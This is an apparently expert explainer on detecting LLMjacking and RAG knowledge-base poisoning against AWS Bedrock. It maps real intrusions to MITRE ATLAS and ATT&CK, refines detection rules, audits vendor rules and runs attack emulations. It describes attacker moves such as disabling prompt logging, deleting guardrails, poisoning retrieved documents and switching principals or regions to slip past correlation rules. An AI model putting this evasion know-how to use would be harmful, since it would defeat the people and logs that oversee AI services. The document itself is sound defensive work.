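- **Feasible** means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated** means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized** means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

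These levels help correct CyberDefenders' claim that ATLAS's case studies are "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals". MITRE says the catalogue is based on both real attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. A retailer with limited time could filter for Realized techniques and deal with those first.

The levels broadly match the public record of attacks on cloud AI. MITRE rates the use of stolen credentials and access to a model through its API as Realized, and LLMjackers do both. It rates RAG Poisoning and changing an agent's configuration as Demonstrated. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) is the method behind the retailer's knowledge base, and RAG Poisoning covers planting a false document there. Researchers at XM Cyber have tested attacks like these, but reports of real intrusions rarely mention them.

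The level does not show how common a technique is. One known incident is enough for Realized, so a technique with that label may have been used only once or may be used every day. Attackers may also have used a Demonstrated technique without anyone reporting it, especially one like document poisoning, which the default logs can miss.

A few ratings depend on what the attacker wanted. Cost Harvesting, which means driving up the victim's bill for AI services, is rated only Feasible, even though LLMjacking can be very expensive for its victims. MITRE reserves Cost Harvesting for attackers who set out to harm the victim financially, and distinguishes it from resource hijacking, in which attackers use the victim's resources for their own purposes. LLMjackers want to use the model or resell access to it, and the victim's bill is a side effect.

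This distinction matters little for detection, because a surge of model calls looks much the same in CloudTrail whether the caller is selling access or trying to harm the account's owner. The same rule can catch both. The analyst may never learn enough about the motive to choose the right label.

### The November 2025 intrusion in both catalogues

The table gives the closest technique in each catalogue for each main step of the eight-minute takeover and what followed. Some matches are judgement calls that another analyst might make differently.

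| What the attacker did | Closest match in ATLAS | Closest match in ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Found working AWS keys in public buckets | Unsecured Credentials | Unsecured Credentials |
| Used the keys to enter the account | Valid Accounts | Valid Accounts |
| Surveyed AWS services and listed Bedrock's models | Cloud Service Discovery | Cloud Service Discovery |
| Replaced a Lambda function's code to act as an administrator | No close match | Serverless Execution |
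| Created new keys for existing users | No close match | Account Manipulation |
| Created a new administrator | No close match | Create Account |
| Collected files from S3 | Data from Information Repositories | Data from Cloud Storage |
| Checked whether prompt logging was on | Cloud Service Discovery | Cloud Service Discovery |
| Called nine models | AI Model Inference API Access | Cloud Service Hijacking |
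| Started a GPU server | AI Development Workspaces (a loose match) | Create Cloud Instance |

Only one of the ten steps, calling the models, is specific to AI. Listing the models and checking the prompt log also involved Bedrock, but both are examples of an ordinary cloud technique. MITRE links its ATLAS entry for that technique to the ATT&CK entry. The other seven steps could occur in an intrusion at a company that has never used AI.

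Three steps have no close match in ATLAS, although some of its entries have similar names. Establish Accounts covers accounts that attackers open with outside services, not new users in the victim's account. Serverless, a sub-technique, covers functions that attackers rent for themselves, not functions they take over. AI Development Workspaces describes attackers getting their own computing power to develop an attack, but in November the GPU server ran in the victim's account.

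These gaps matter because the attacker gained control before the first model call, by replacing the function's code and creating a key for an administrator. A team that planned its detection from ATLAS alone could watch for unusual model use and miss the earlier takeover.

Even the one AI-specific match is imperfect. MITRE describes access to a model's API as a way to learn about the model, prepare an attack on it or feed it harmful data. Someone who steals access so they can chat with Claude, or sell it to people who do, does none of these. ATT&CK's entry for Cloud Service Hijacking fits better because it covers attackers who use a victim's cloud services for their own purposes, and it mentions LLMjacking.

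CyberDefenders sums up the relationship between the catalogues as "ATT&CK gets you to the model. ATLAS attacks it." This describes Microsoft's exercise well, since the red team studied the model and then fooled it. In November, however, the attacker reached the models and used them much as a paying customer would, so the table has no step from AI Attack Staging.

The table would look different for other attacks. An intruder who replaced the retailer's returns policy would be using RAG Poisoning, and one who gave its agent new instructions would be using Modify AI Agent Configuration. MITRE links neither technique to one in ATT&CK. Vectra AI's *How MITRE ATLAS Helps Detect LLM Attacks in Cloud AI* maps attacks on cloud AI to techniques that include prompt injection, which the November attacker didn't need. ATLAS is therefore more useful to a company worried about its application than to one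 worried mainly about its bill.

### Is ATLAS still too generic for the cloud?

In July 2024, Torkura complained that ATLAS was too generic to describe attacks inside a particular cloud service. MITRE has since added several of the most relevant entries: RAG Poisoning in March 2025, Cloud Service Discovery in April 2025, and Modify AI Agent Configuration in September 2025. Torkura's main example, an attacker who poisons a Bedrock knowledge base through its S3 bucket, now clearly fits under RAG Poisoning.

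The complaint is still partly true. The platform labels on ATLAS techniques are "Predictive AI", "Generative AI", "Agentic AI" and "Enterprise", so a defender can't filter for techniques that apply to cloud services. The RAG Poisoning entry describes an attacker placing altered documents where the system will index them, but it doesn't mention storage buckets, knowledge base syncs or data events.

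Deleting the retailer's guardrail is also hard to classify. MITRE mentions disabling an agent's security controls under Modify AI Agent Configuration and removing guardrails under LLM Jailbreak, so an analyst could label a DeleteGuardrail event as either. Turning off the prompt log is even harder to classify, because ATLAS defines its Defense Evasion tactic as avoiding detection by "AI-enabled security software". ATT&CK, by contrast, has long had an entry for disabling cloud logs.

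Some of this generality is deliberate, because a technique should apply to many systems. An entry about S3 buckets would be of little use to an Azure customer. Cloud-specific detail belongs in procedures, which ATLAS records in its case studies. But each case study describes one attack on one system, and the retailer may not find one about a system like its own.

In 2025, Trend Micro contributed a case study of an attack path through container registries in the cloud. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, sometimes including an AI model, and a registry stores these packages. If a registry accepts changes from outsiders, an attacker can download a package, alter the model inside and upload it again for the victim to run. MITRE rates compromise of a container registry as Demonstrated.

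This case study is useful to the many companies that run their own models, but much less so to the retailer. The retailer's assistant calls a model that AWS stores and runs, so the retailer has no model file in a registry for an attacker to replace.

### How much help each catalogue gives with detection

The catalogues differ most in detection guidance. In October 2025, MITRE added detection strategies and analytics to ATT&CK (SecurityWeek, *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*, 2025). A detection strategy is a high-level approach to detecting a particular technique, and an analytic adapts it to a particular platform.

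A year later, version 20 had 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics for enterprise systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). That is an average of about 2.5 analytics per strategy. The version also had 227 enterprise techniques and 479 sub-techniques, or 706 in total, so there is almost one strategy for each.

These figures measure how much guidance exists but not how well it works. A company still has to write the query for its own SIEM and decide which principals normally perform the action. But a team that wanted to detect new keys for existing users, for example, would have a starting point.

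ATLAS's technique entries contain a description, references, an ATT&CK link where there is one, and a maturity level, but no field for detection. The nearest thing is a mitigation that recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs, which is sensible but doesn't tell the retailer which events should raise an alert. CyberDefenders suggests comparing a company's existing logs with ATLAS's techniques to find the gaps, but the company's team has to work out for itself what each technique would look like in its logs.

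MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques, doesn't fill the gap either. It connects attacks with defences through the digital objects that both involve, such as files and user accounts. Valid Accounts is one of the techniques LLMjackers use most, but MITRE's *Valid Accounts*, the D3FEND page for the ATLAS version, lists no such objects yet and is open to contributions.

AWS's own technique catalogue gives the most specific help. It builds on ATT&CK and adds entries for attacks on AWS services, including one for Bedrock that names the relevant CloudTrail events. An engineer can search for those names directly, which ATLAS's description of model access doesn't allow. However, the catalogue covers only AWS, and a detection rule needs more than an event name because the retailer's assistant produces the same events.

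For ATLAS techniques such as Valid Accounts, Unsecured Credentials and Cloud Service Discovery, defenders can follow the link to ATT&CK and use the guidance there. MITRE gives no ATT&CK counterpart for AI Model Inference API Access, RAG Poisoning or Modify AI Agent Configuration. Defenders therefore have the least guidance for the techniques that ATLAS adds to ATT&CK.

MITRE publishes ATLAS in formats that ATT&CK's tools can read, which makes it easier to use the two catalogues together, but the links between them need maintenance. In April 2026, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced that ATT&CK had split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. ATLAS still had the single older tactic in July, so a company that sorts its alerts by tactic would have to decide which new tactic each of ATLAS's Defense Evasion techniques belongs to.

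The division between ATLAS and ATT&CK may also be changing, since MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK in version 20. Nearly every enterprise technique in ATT&CK has a detection strategy, so an AI attack listed there is more likely to come with detection guidance than one listed only in ATLAS.

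## How is an attack technique turned into a detection rule?

To write a detection rule, an engineer works out which log events an attack generates, then looks for a combination of them that legitimate users rarely produce. The second part is harder because the first version of a rule usually matches plenty of harmless activity. LLMjacking on Bedrock is a good example because CloudTrail records its main steps by default.

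### From the technique to its events

An engineer can start from a technique listed in MITRE ATLAS. Mooney's *Abusing AI infrastructure* places LLMjacking under Cloud Service Discovery. That technique covers searching for a model but not using it, and a rule for LLMjacking should detect both.

The exact steps come from incident reports and captured tools:

| Step | CloudTrail event | Attackers who took it | Who else does it |
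|---|---|---|---|
| Check whose credential it is | GetCallerIdentity | The key-testing scripts that McCloskey examined | Almost any deployment script |
| List the models | ListFoundationModels | The same scripts, and the intruders of September and November 2025 | Developers, inventory tools |
| Check whether prompt logging is on | GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration | The attackers in Brucato's 2024 case, and the November 2025 intruder | Administrators, compliance scanners |
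| Call a model | InvokeModel, Converse or their streaming versions | All of them | Every application that uses Bedrock |

GetCallerIdentity belongs to AWS's Security Token Service, so a search limited to Bedrock events would miss it. Some attackers also skip steps. The four events AWS published from the September intrusion include no identity check and no logging check.

### Three versions of one rule

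The company from the base-rate example makes one million model calls a day, 20 of them malicious. In this example, each malicious call is a separate attack in which an intruder tries a different stolen credential. Few companies would face 20 such attacks in a day, but using the same number keeps the figures comparable with the earlier ones. All the figures are invented.

The first version looks for a single event:

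```
VERSION 1
alert when a principal successfully calls a model
    that it has not called in the last 30 days
```

This rule catches 18 of the 20 attacks. It misses the other two because the intruder calls a model that the credential's owner already uses. If 0.1% of harmless calls also match, because developers try new releases and new applications have no history, the company still gets about 1,000 false alerts a day.

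The engineer reads through a day of these alerts and finds that most of the principals called a new model and did nothing else of interest. The second version therefore asks for the earlier steps as well:

```
VERSION 2
alert when the same principal, within 60 minutes,
    checks whose credential it is using,
    lists the available models,
    checks whether prompt logging is on,
    and then successfully calls a model
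        that it has not called in the last 30 days
```

Only 20 harmless sessions a day match the rule, mostly from tools that evaluate new models and scripts that set up new applications. But the rule now catches just 12 attacks, because four intruders skip the logging check and two switch credentials partway through.

The third version uses the company's inventory to remove the remaining harmless causes:

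```
VERSION 3
same as version 2, except do not alert if
    the inventory lists the model as approved for that principal,
    or lists the principal as a tool for evaluating models
```

This removes 18 of the 20 false alerts, but also two real ones, because two intruders had stolen an evaluation tool's credentials. The last column is based on an assumed 10 to 20 minutes per alert, the time Li and colleagues reported for a serious one.

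| Version | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision | Recall | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single event | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 90% | 170–339 |
| 2. Sequence | 12 | 20 | 37.5% | 60% | 5–11 |
| 3. Sequence and inventory | 10 | 2 | 83% | 50% | 2–4 |

Adding a condition to a rule can only remove alerts, so it can't raise recall. It raises precision if it removes a larger share of the false alerts than of the real ones. Version 2 keeps two thirds of version 1's real alerts and 2% of its false ones, which is a very good tradeoff for a company that could not have read 1,018 alerts a day.

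The logging check is the most doubtful condition. If the engineer made it optional, the rule would catch 16 attacks instead of 12, but precision would fall from 37.5% to 12% if 100 more harmless sessions a day also matched. Version 3 misses half the attacks, so the company would still need another way to catch those, such as an alarm on total token use.

### How AWS joined four events into one attack

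A sequence rule needs a field that identifies the same actor in every event. AWS's reconstruction of the September 2025 intrusion shows which fields can do this.

The intruder exploited a flaw in a web application that let outsiders make its server send requests for them. They used it to reach the server's metadata service, an internal address where the server gets its temporary credentials. The older version of that service gives credentials to anyone who can send it a simple request, so the intruder obtained the credentials for the server's role, "webdev".

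| Time (UTC) | Region | Event | What else the event shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:53:49 | us-east-1 | CreateUser, denied | The credentials came from the older metadata service. The new user's name would have been "adm1n", with a digit in place of the "i" |
| 15:59:29 | us-east-1 | ConsoleLogin, successful | The login had no second step, and came from a browser on Windows |
| 17:20:00 | us-east-2 | ListFoundationModels | The request came from a console session |
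| 17:25:48 | us-east-2 | Converse | The model was Amazon Nova Pro, with 944 tokens in and 126 out |

AWS links the events by the role, the source IP address, and the field showing that the credentials came from the older metadata service. In the extracts AWS published, the address appears in only two events and the metadata field in one, though the full records may contain more. The only identifier in all four extracts is the session identifier, which combines the role's name with the server's ID number. It is more useful than the role's name alone because several servers can share a role, and responders used the ID number to find the one the intruder had broken into.

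The investigation also shows that a rule has to search across regions and over a long enough period. The intruder changed region between the second and third events, which AWS considers almost certainly deliberate. A rule that searched each region separately could not have linked all four events. The first and last events were 92 minutes apart, so a 60-minute window would have been too short. A longer window would help, but it would also let more unrelated events match.

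AWS recommends two other fields that need more caution. One, invokedBy, appears when an AWS service makes a call on a customer's behalf. The field was missing in September, which was consistent with an intruder using the credentials directly, but it is also missing when an ordinary application calls Bedrock directly.

AWS suggests sorting events by their read-only label to separate an intruder's information gathering from their harmful actions. It describes the Converse call as a write, but CloudTrail can label model calls read-only, so this sorting could class them as information gathering.

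A rule with no connection to AI could have caught this intruder first. The website detection.fyi, which republishes public detection rules, lists an Elastic rule that flags console logins made with a server's credentials. Servers make API calls and have no reason to sign in to a web page, so Elastic rates the rule's noise as low. The September login matches this rule and came 80 minutes before the intruder's first Bedrock event.

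### When the attacker changes address or identity

The November 2025 attacker kept changing IP addresses, which would defeat any rule that groups events by address. Grouping by principal works only as long as the attacker keeps using the same one, and this attacker used 19. They listed the models early on and called them only after taking over other users. If a different principal made those calls, version 2 would not have linked them to the listing and would have raised no alert.

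Grouping by account would bring all the events back together, but it would also include everyone else's. In the example, harmless principals make 1,000 calls a day to models that are new to them, or about 40 in the hour after any listing, so nearly every developer who listed the models would set off the rule.

A better approach is to track when one principal gives another access. When someone creates an access key for a user, CloudTrail records both the creator and the user, so a rule could treat the two as a single actor for the next few hours. It could do the same when a principal assumes a role. This would have suited the November attack, in which the intruder created keys for four existing users. It works badly at a company where one automation tool creates credentials for hundreds of applications, because the rule would treat all of them as one actor.

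A changing address can also be a warning sign. One of the Elastic rules on detection.fyi flags a principal that calls Bedrock models from at least three countries and three IP addresses within the rule's search window. Another flags calls from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in time. Elastic reasons that resellers pass one stolen credential to many buyers.

These rules should work well for the retailer's assistant, which always calls from the same servers. They are less reliable for employees, whose company network may route their traffic through other countries. They also miss an attacker who uses only IP addresses in the victim's country.

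### What the published rules match

Engineers can start from the rules that Splunk and Elastic publish for Bedrock. Several detect refused requests. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Invoke Model Access Denied* detects model calls that AWS refuses. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Unauthorized Foundation Model Access Attempt* (2026) detects refused requests to enable a model for the whole account, and Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* detects users who repeatedly try models they aren't allowed to use. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Prompt or Completion Containing Credentials* (2026) searches the prompt log for secrets.

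| Rule | What sets it off | Harmless causes its publisher lists |
|---|---|---|
| Splunk, refused model calls | One InvokeModel call that ends in "access denied" | Permission tests, changes of role, automation with outdated credentials |
| Elastic, refused requests to unlock a model | One refused request | New roles without their full permissions, automation that runs too early, teams experimenting |
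| Elastic, repeated use of denied models | Several refusals for one user and model | Misunderstandings, overly strict policies |
| Elastic, listing followed by a call | A long-term key that does both within 15 minutes | A developer using Bedrock for the first time |
| Elastic, credentials in prompts or answers | Text that looks like a key | Example keys copied from documentation |

The first three rules respond to refusals, so they catch an intruder whose stolen credential doesn't work but miss the more dangerous intruder whose credential does. Elastic describes its unlocking rule as a way to spot principals that AWS "repeatedly" refuses, but the query fires on a single refusal, which probably explains why Elastic gives the rule a low severity.

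Elastic rates the listing rule high severity because it assumes that legitimate production workloads nearly always run under roles, not long-term keys. Restricting the rule to long-term keys reduces false positives, but it is also why the rule would have missed the September intruder. Without that restriction, the rule would also flag every developer who works under a role.

A detection rule can miss activity because its query omits a relevant API call. Splunk's rule matches InvokeModel but not Converse, which the newer key-testing scripts use. Elastic's credentials rule matches only Converse and its streaming version, although its guide refers to InvokeModel too. An application that uses InvokeModel could therefore send passwords to a model without triggering an alert.

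Splunk's rule is also disabled by default. Once someone enables it, it runs hourly, and each search excludes the most recent ten minutes, presumably to give late events time to arrive. An analyst therefore learns of a refused call 10 to 70 minutes after it happens.

Rules that count calls need a threshold. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* uses 500 calls by one principal to one model. Elastic wrote it to catch people testing whether particular records were in a model's training data, but it would also match an LLMjacker who made that many calls, as well as the retailer's assistant, which makes 500 calls in about seven minutes. Elastic describes the rule as tuned to "the loud case" and advises combining it with other evidence.

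In Splunk's product, the rule for refused calls can add 50 points to a user's risk score when it fires, so that several weak signs add up to a strong one. However, each user has a separate score, so an attacker who keeps changing principals splits the points among several scores and keeps each one lower.

### Errors in the labels

Publishers label their rules with techniques from ATT&CK or ATLAS. Companies use these labels to see which attacks they can detect, but the labels aren't always right.

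In July, Elastic tagged the credentials rule "Mitre Atlas: LLM06", but ATLAS has no such technique. ATLAS technique numbers start with "AML", and LLM06 comes from a separate list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, published by OWASP, a software security non-profit.

Even within OWASP's list, LLM06 has had two meanings. In the older edition, as an Elastic article on the list shows, it meant sensitive information disclosure, which fits the rule. In the newer edition, according to Elastic's *Guide to the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, it means excessive agency, which has little to do with a password in a prompt. The tag was probably a mistake, since detection.fyi listed no other rule under it in July. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Containing Credentials*, a similar rule for agents, has two real ATLAS numbers.

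The error doesn't affect when the rule fires, and the rule's ATT&CK label, Unsecured Credentials, is sensible. But a company that searched its rules by the correct ATLAS number would miss this one. Elastic's older tags can cause the same problem, because the rule on denied models is tagged "T0034" instead of the full number, AML.T0034.

Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Security* labels both guardrail deletion and the removal of prompt logging as ATT&CK's Disable or Modify Cloud Log. The label is correct for prompt logging but wrong for guardrail deletion, because a guardrail is a filter, not a log. A company relying on these labels could believe it had two ways to detect log tampering when it had one. The page also wrongly describes LLMjacking as attackers who "compute their own responses to bypass security controls".

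Publishers can also choose different labels for similar activity without either being clearly wrong. Splunk labels failed attempts to list Bedrock's models as Cloud Infrastructure Discovery. Elastic labels successful attempts as Cloud Service Discovery in ATT&CK and as Discover AI Artifacts in ATLAS, although ATLAS also has a Cloud Service Discovery entry that mentions Bedrock. A company that uses both vendors' rules could count one kind of activity as three techniques. Counting labels is therefore a poor way to measure what a company can detect, and only a rule's query reliably shows what the rule matches.

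Elastic published the listing rule in June with only ATT&CK labels. By October it had added ATLAS labels, with a note that they refer to the August release.

### The providers' own detectors

Version 1 of the worked rule uses a simple baseline, the models each principal has called in the past 30 days. Cloud providers sell detectors that build more complicated baselines automatically. Amazon's detector, GuardDuty AI Protection, entered preview in July. The entries for Microsoft and Google describe their products as of 2025.

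| Detector | What it learns from | What it reports | What the customer can't inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon GuardDuty AI Protection | CloudTrail events: who called which model, from where, with what software, and how many tokens they used | Unusual model calls, unusual token volumes, prompt injection that a guardrail detected | The trained model and its thresholds |
| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | Prompts and answers, access patterns, and Microsoft's intelligence on attackers | Jailbreak attempts, leaked credentials, suspicious addresses, unusual request volumes | How it scores a prompt, and its thresholds |
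| Google Security Command Center | Google Cloud's audit logs | A principal's first use of an AI function, access from a new place, unusual use of service accounts | How much history it compares, and its thresholds |

Microsoft's detector has the most information because it can access the text. Google's detector depends partly on Data Access logs, which are off by default.

GuardDuty has an advantage over a company's own rules because it doesn't depend on the company's logs. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, it collects Bedrock's data events through its own channel, whose settings the company can't change. The company doesn't have to turn on data events first, and an intruder who switches off the company's trail doesn't stop GuardDuty from receiving them, although one with administrator rights could disable GuardDuty itself. The channel feeds only GuardDuty, so analysts still need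 the company's own logs to see what else happened around a finding.

GuardDuty learns which model calls are normal for each principal and each account. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*, it reports anomalies such as a call from a new IP address or to a model that the principal has never used. The account-level baseline could help detect "burn and rotate" attackers, whose new service accounts have no history of their own, but AWS doesn't explain how GuardDuty weighs the two baselines.

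GuardDuty names its finding for unusual token volumes Cost Harvesting, after the ATLAS technique, but it can't determine whether the intruder wanted to do financial harm. All three AI Protection findings have low severity by default, so analysts who receive only high-severity alerts would never see them.

GuardDuty's anomaly detector can easily flag authorised work. *GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services* (2026) describes a test by an engineer at Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy. The engineer turned the feature on, set up a guardrail and sent Bedrock some test prompts, including a prompt injection. About ten minutes later, GuardDuty had reported the injection and also flagged the engineer's own model calls as unusual.

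Ten minutes is too short for GuardDuty to learn a user's normal behavior. It may have used older records, since the account already had the basic GuardDuty service, or it may treat a principal with little history as unusual. AWS's documentation doesn't give a learning period that would show which explanation is right. One test can't show how often such false positives occur, but a company that turns the feature on should expect some when developers try new models.

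Hand-written rules can use baselines too. detection.fyi lists an Elastic rule for Google's Vertex AI that raises an alert the first time in 14 days that a caller uses a model from a particular network, such as a hosting company's. GuardDuty also uses the caller's network, along with several other features that an engineer would otherwise have to combine and tune by hand. But anyone can read Elastic's rule, change the 14 days to 30, or exclude a known tool.

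The difference matters most when an attack raises no alert. If version 3 misses an attack, the engineer can find the condition it didn't meet and decide whether to relax it. GuardDuty doesn't show whether the activity fell just below a threshold or looked entirely normal, so the engineer can only repeat the attack with small changes to see which ones trigger an alert.

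## How is an attack emulated safely in a cloud account?

A security team emulates a cloud attack by repeating the steps of a real one in an account it controls. The team knows what it did and when, so it can compare the resulting logs and alerts with those it expected.

### How emulation differs from other security tests

A vulnerability scanner compares software and settings with a list of known problems. At the retailer, it might report that the web server's role can write to the bucket behind the knowledge base, but not whether anyone would notice an intruder using that permission.

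Penetration testers look for ways in and report the weaknesses they exploit. Strike's *Cloud penetration testing* describes such a test as the way to learn which configuration errors matter in practice. A red team pursues a goal, such as changing what the assistant tells customers, by any route it can find, usually without warning the analysts.

*Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines adversary emulation as replicating the techniques of a particular attacker group to see whether an organisation can detect or block them. Emulation follows a script, which makes the test repeatable. If the team changes only a detection rule and runs the same steps again, any difference in the alerts should come from that change.

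In practice, the terms "red teaming" and "emulation" overlap. In 2026, Torkura used "red teaming" for a set of Bedrock exercises that customers can run from Mitigant's emulation platform.

### Chaos engineering and CloudStrike

Cloud attack emulation also draws on chaos engineering, in which engineers cause failures in their own systems to find weaknesses before they lead to a real failure. Netflix's Chaos Monkey is the most famous example, according to *Chaos Engineering for Enhanced Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021).

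Torkura worked on a security version of chaos engineering at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany before co-founding Mitigant. *Security Chaos Engineering for Cloud Services* (Torkura, Sukmana and colleagues, 2019) introduced CloudStrike, a tool that injects security faults into a cloud account instead of reliability faults. *CloudStrike* (Torkura, Sukmana and colleagues, 2020) described a loop in which the tool injects faults, monitors and analyses the result, and plans the next round. Torkura's team ran it on AWS and Google Cloud and used the weaknesses it found to tighten the settings there.

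Torkura, Sukmana and colleagues (2020) also used CloudStrike to test a detector in *Continuous Auditing & Threat Detection in Multi-Cloud Infrastructure*. They set up 50 user accounts, half on AWS and half on Google Cloud. CloudStrike can randomly alter 30%, 60% or 90% of an environment by creating, deleting and changing resources, and the researchers chose 60% for their performance tests. To measure detection, they counted the injected faults and compared them with the detector's alerts.

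At first, some of the alerts were false because AWS returns access policies in batches of 100 and the detector had read only the first batch. The researchers fixed the error and reported a detection rate of over 98%. That figure is weak evidence of precision in daily use, because the detector compared the account with a saved record of how it should look, and the changes came from CloudStrike rather than from engineers' routine work.

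Random faults also don't resemble an intruder working towards a goal, so the researchers replayed the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One using CloudGoat, a free kit for building deliberately vulnerable AWS environments. They exploited a misconfigured proxy to get a server's credentials from its metadata service, as the September 2025 intruder did, and then copied files from S3. CloudTrail was on throughout, but nobody was monitoring it.

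### The emulation cycle

One round of emulation has eight steps:

1. Choose a technique, preferably one that attackers have used against similar systems.
2. Build a test environment with the same logging and detection rules as the real one.
3. Write down which events and alerts each action should produce.
4. Run the actions and note the exact times.
5. Compare the expected events and alerts with the actual ones.
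6. Fix the gap, for example by turning on a log or changing a rule.
7. Clean up.
8. Run the same test again, both now and after later changes to the system.

The third step is easy to skip, but a team that skips it may assume the logs are complete. AWS's technique catalogue lists CloudTrail event names, which give the team a starting point.

*Super Charging Cloud Detection & Response with Security Chaos Engineering* (Torkura, 2023) describes two such comparisons. The first tested the hypothesis that the company's tools would detect someone stopping a CloudTrail trail. When the emulation stopped a trail, Datadog's SIEM raised an alert.

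The second test copied files out of a bucket by abusing S3's replication service, which companies normally use for backups. The SIEM recorded two of the preparatory changes but marked both as "INFO", a level analysts may never read, and missed the copying. GuardDuty reported the same activity as a high-severity anomaly. Torkura concluded that the SIEM needed a rule to combine the preparatory changes into one serious alert.

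When an expected alert doesn't appear, the team has to find out where the process failed. Rewriting the rule before checking the log can waste days. The action may have failed, in which case there was no successful attack to detect. If it succeeded, the team checks the log next. If the log has the event, the SIEM may not have received it, or may have received it after the rule's search had finished. If the event arrived in time, the rule is probably at fault.

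### Safeguards

The safest place for an emulation is a separate AWS account with no customer data and no connection to production systems. Its logs should go to the same SIEM as production logs, because otherwise the test is little guide to what analysts would see in a real attack. Begimher and colleagues at AWS also launch their attacks from a machine in a second account so that the activity appears to come from outside.

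A separate test account lacks production's history and noise, so a rule that looks for unusual behaviour may work there and fail in production. Torkura argues for testing before and after deployment, because models, permissions and documents keep changing. A team can reduce the risk of testing in production by using only small, reversible actions there and running destructive ones in the test account.

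Spending also needs a limit, and Torkura points out that Bedrock doesn't come with one. The team can build a limit into the test by choosing a cheap model, fixing the number of calls and keeping answers short. To trigger Elastic's rule for 500 calls to one model, the team could send 600 calls of 20 tokens each, which would cost about 19 cents at the price Brucato used for Claude 2. Reproducing the 61,000 requests that Sysdig recorded in three hours would cost more without testing that rule any better.

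Test documents should contain invented data, and the team should know how to undo each action before taking it. Bucket versioning, for example, keeps the old copy of a replaced file. But some effects can't be undone. If the team turns off prompt logging for ten minutes, turning it back on won't recover the conversations from that period, so this test shouldn't be run in production.

Providers also set rules for testing. According to Strike, AWS allows customers to assess the security of their own AWS infrastructure, but not the provider's. The team should read the current policy for each service it plans to test and ask the provider about anything that could affect other customers, such as a flood of requests. Someone in the company's SOC should also know about the test, or the analysts may shut down systems in response.

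### A worked exercise: one altered document

The retailer may want to know whether it would notice someone changing a document its assistant draws on. Torkura's *Bedrock or Bedsand* describes this attack and reports that most detection products missed Mitigant's emulated attacks on Bedrock. It doesn't name the products or say how many there were, so the retailer's best option is to test its own detection products.

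The team builds a small copy of the knowledge base in a test account and fills it with documents about invented products. One document gives customers 30 days to return the "Test Kettle", and the altered version gives them 31. The change is harmless. No other document mentions 31 days, so if that number appears in an answer, the altered file has reached the model.

The team also creates two roles. One plays the content team's publishing system, and the other plays a hijacked web server that has permission to write to the bucket by mistake. The exercise then goes as follows:

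| Action | Expected event | Recorded by default? | What makes it visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The web server's role looks up which bucket feeds the knowledge base | GetKnowledgeBase, ListDataSources, GetDataSource | Yes | Nothing further |
| The same role replaces the document | PutObject | No | CloudTrail data events for S3 |
| An engineer syncs the knowledge base | StartIngestionJob | Yes | Nothing further |
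| Bedrock loads the altered file | An entry in the knowledge base's ingestion log | No | Log delivery for the knowledge base |
| A tester asks about the Test Kettle | Retrieve or RetrieveAndGenerate | No | CloudTrail data events for the knowledge base |

**The first run uses the default settings.** The answer comes back as 31 days, so the emulated attack has worked. CloudTrail shows that the web server's role looked up the knowledge base and that an engineer synced it, but it doesn't show that the document was changed. The lookups are suspicious because a web server has little reason to make them, but an intruder who already knew the bucket's name could skip them.

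**The team then turns on logging for file changes in that bucket.** Tenable's *Ensure that object-level logging for write events is enabled for S3 buckets* recommends this setting as a general security check. On the second run, CloudTrail records a PutObject event with the web server's role, the time and the file's name.

That event still won't appear in CloudTrail's Event history. AWS re:Post's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail* explains that the page never displays data events, even after the customer has turned on logging for them. The engineer has to query the stored logs instead. Someone who checks only Event history could wrongly conclude that the new setting isn't working.

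In the exercise, the ingestion log would show that the altered file had gone from the bucket into the index, but not what had changed in the file. AWS's *Monitor knowledge bases using CloudWatch Logs* explains how to enable this log, and AWS suggests using such logs to confirm which documents a managed knowledge base took in.

With the PutObject event available, the team can write a rule:

```
alert when any principal except the publishing role
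    uploads, replaces or deletes a file
    in a bucket that feeds a knowledge base
```

The rule doesn't wait for a sync, which an engineer might run at any time, and it doesn't try to judge the document's content.

**Three short trials show what the rule can and can't detect.** The rule should fire when the web server's role replaces the file, but not when the publishing role uploads a new kettle manual. It also doesn't fire when a tester uploads the altered policy with the publishing role's credentials, so it misses that attack. To catch it, the team could compare each upload with a list of approved changes, or check that it came from the publishing system's usual address.

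### Testing a published rule with the same exercise

The retailer could also try an existing rule. Splunk's published Bedrock detections cover the deletion of a whole knowledge base, but not changes to a document. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering* (2026) comes closer because it covers syncs, changes to a knowledge base's data sources, and calls that add or delete documents without going through the bucket. Elastic warns that those calls are data events, so the rule gives only partial coverage under default settings.

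The rule doesn't cover S3 uploads, so the web server's role would never appear in its alerts during the exercise. It could still fire on the engineer's sync, depending on a setting that contradicts the rule's description. Elastic describes the rule as detecting the first time "a given identity" makes one of these changes, but the setting checks whether the *account* has had any such change in the past seven days.

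In a new test account, the first sync would therefore raise an alert, and the team might conclude that the rule works. In production, the retailer syncs its knowledge base every few days, so the account would always have a recent change, and an intruder's sync would raise no alert. Running the test twice in the same week would reveal the problem, because the second run would not trigger an alert. Changing the setting from account to identity would help catch an intruder who starts a sync, but not one who waits for an engineer to start one.

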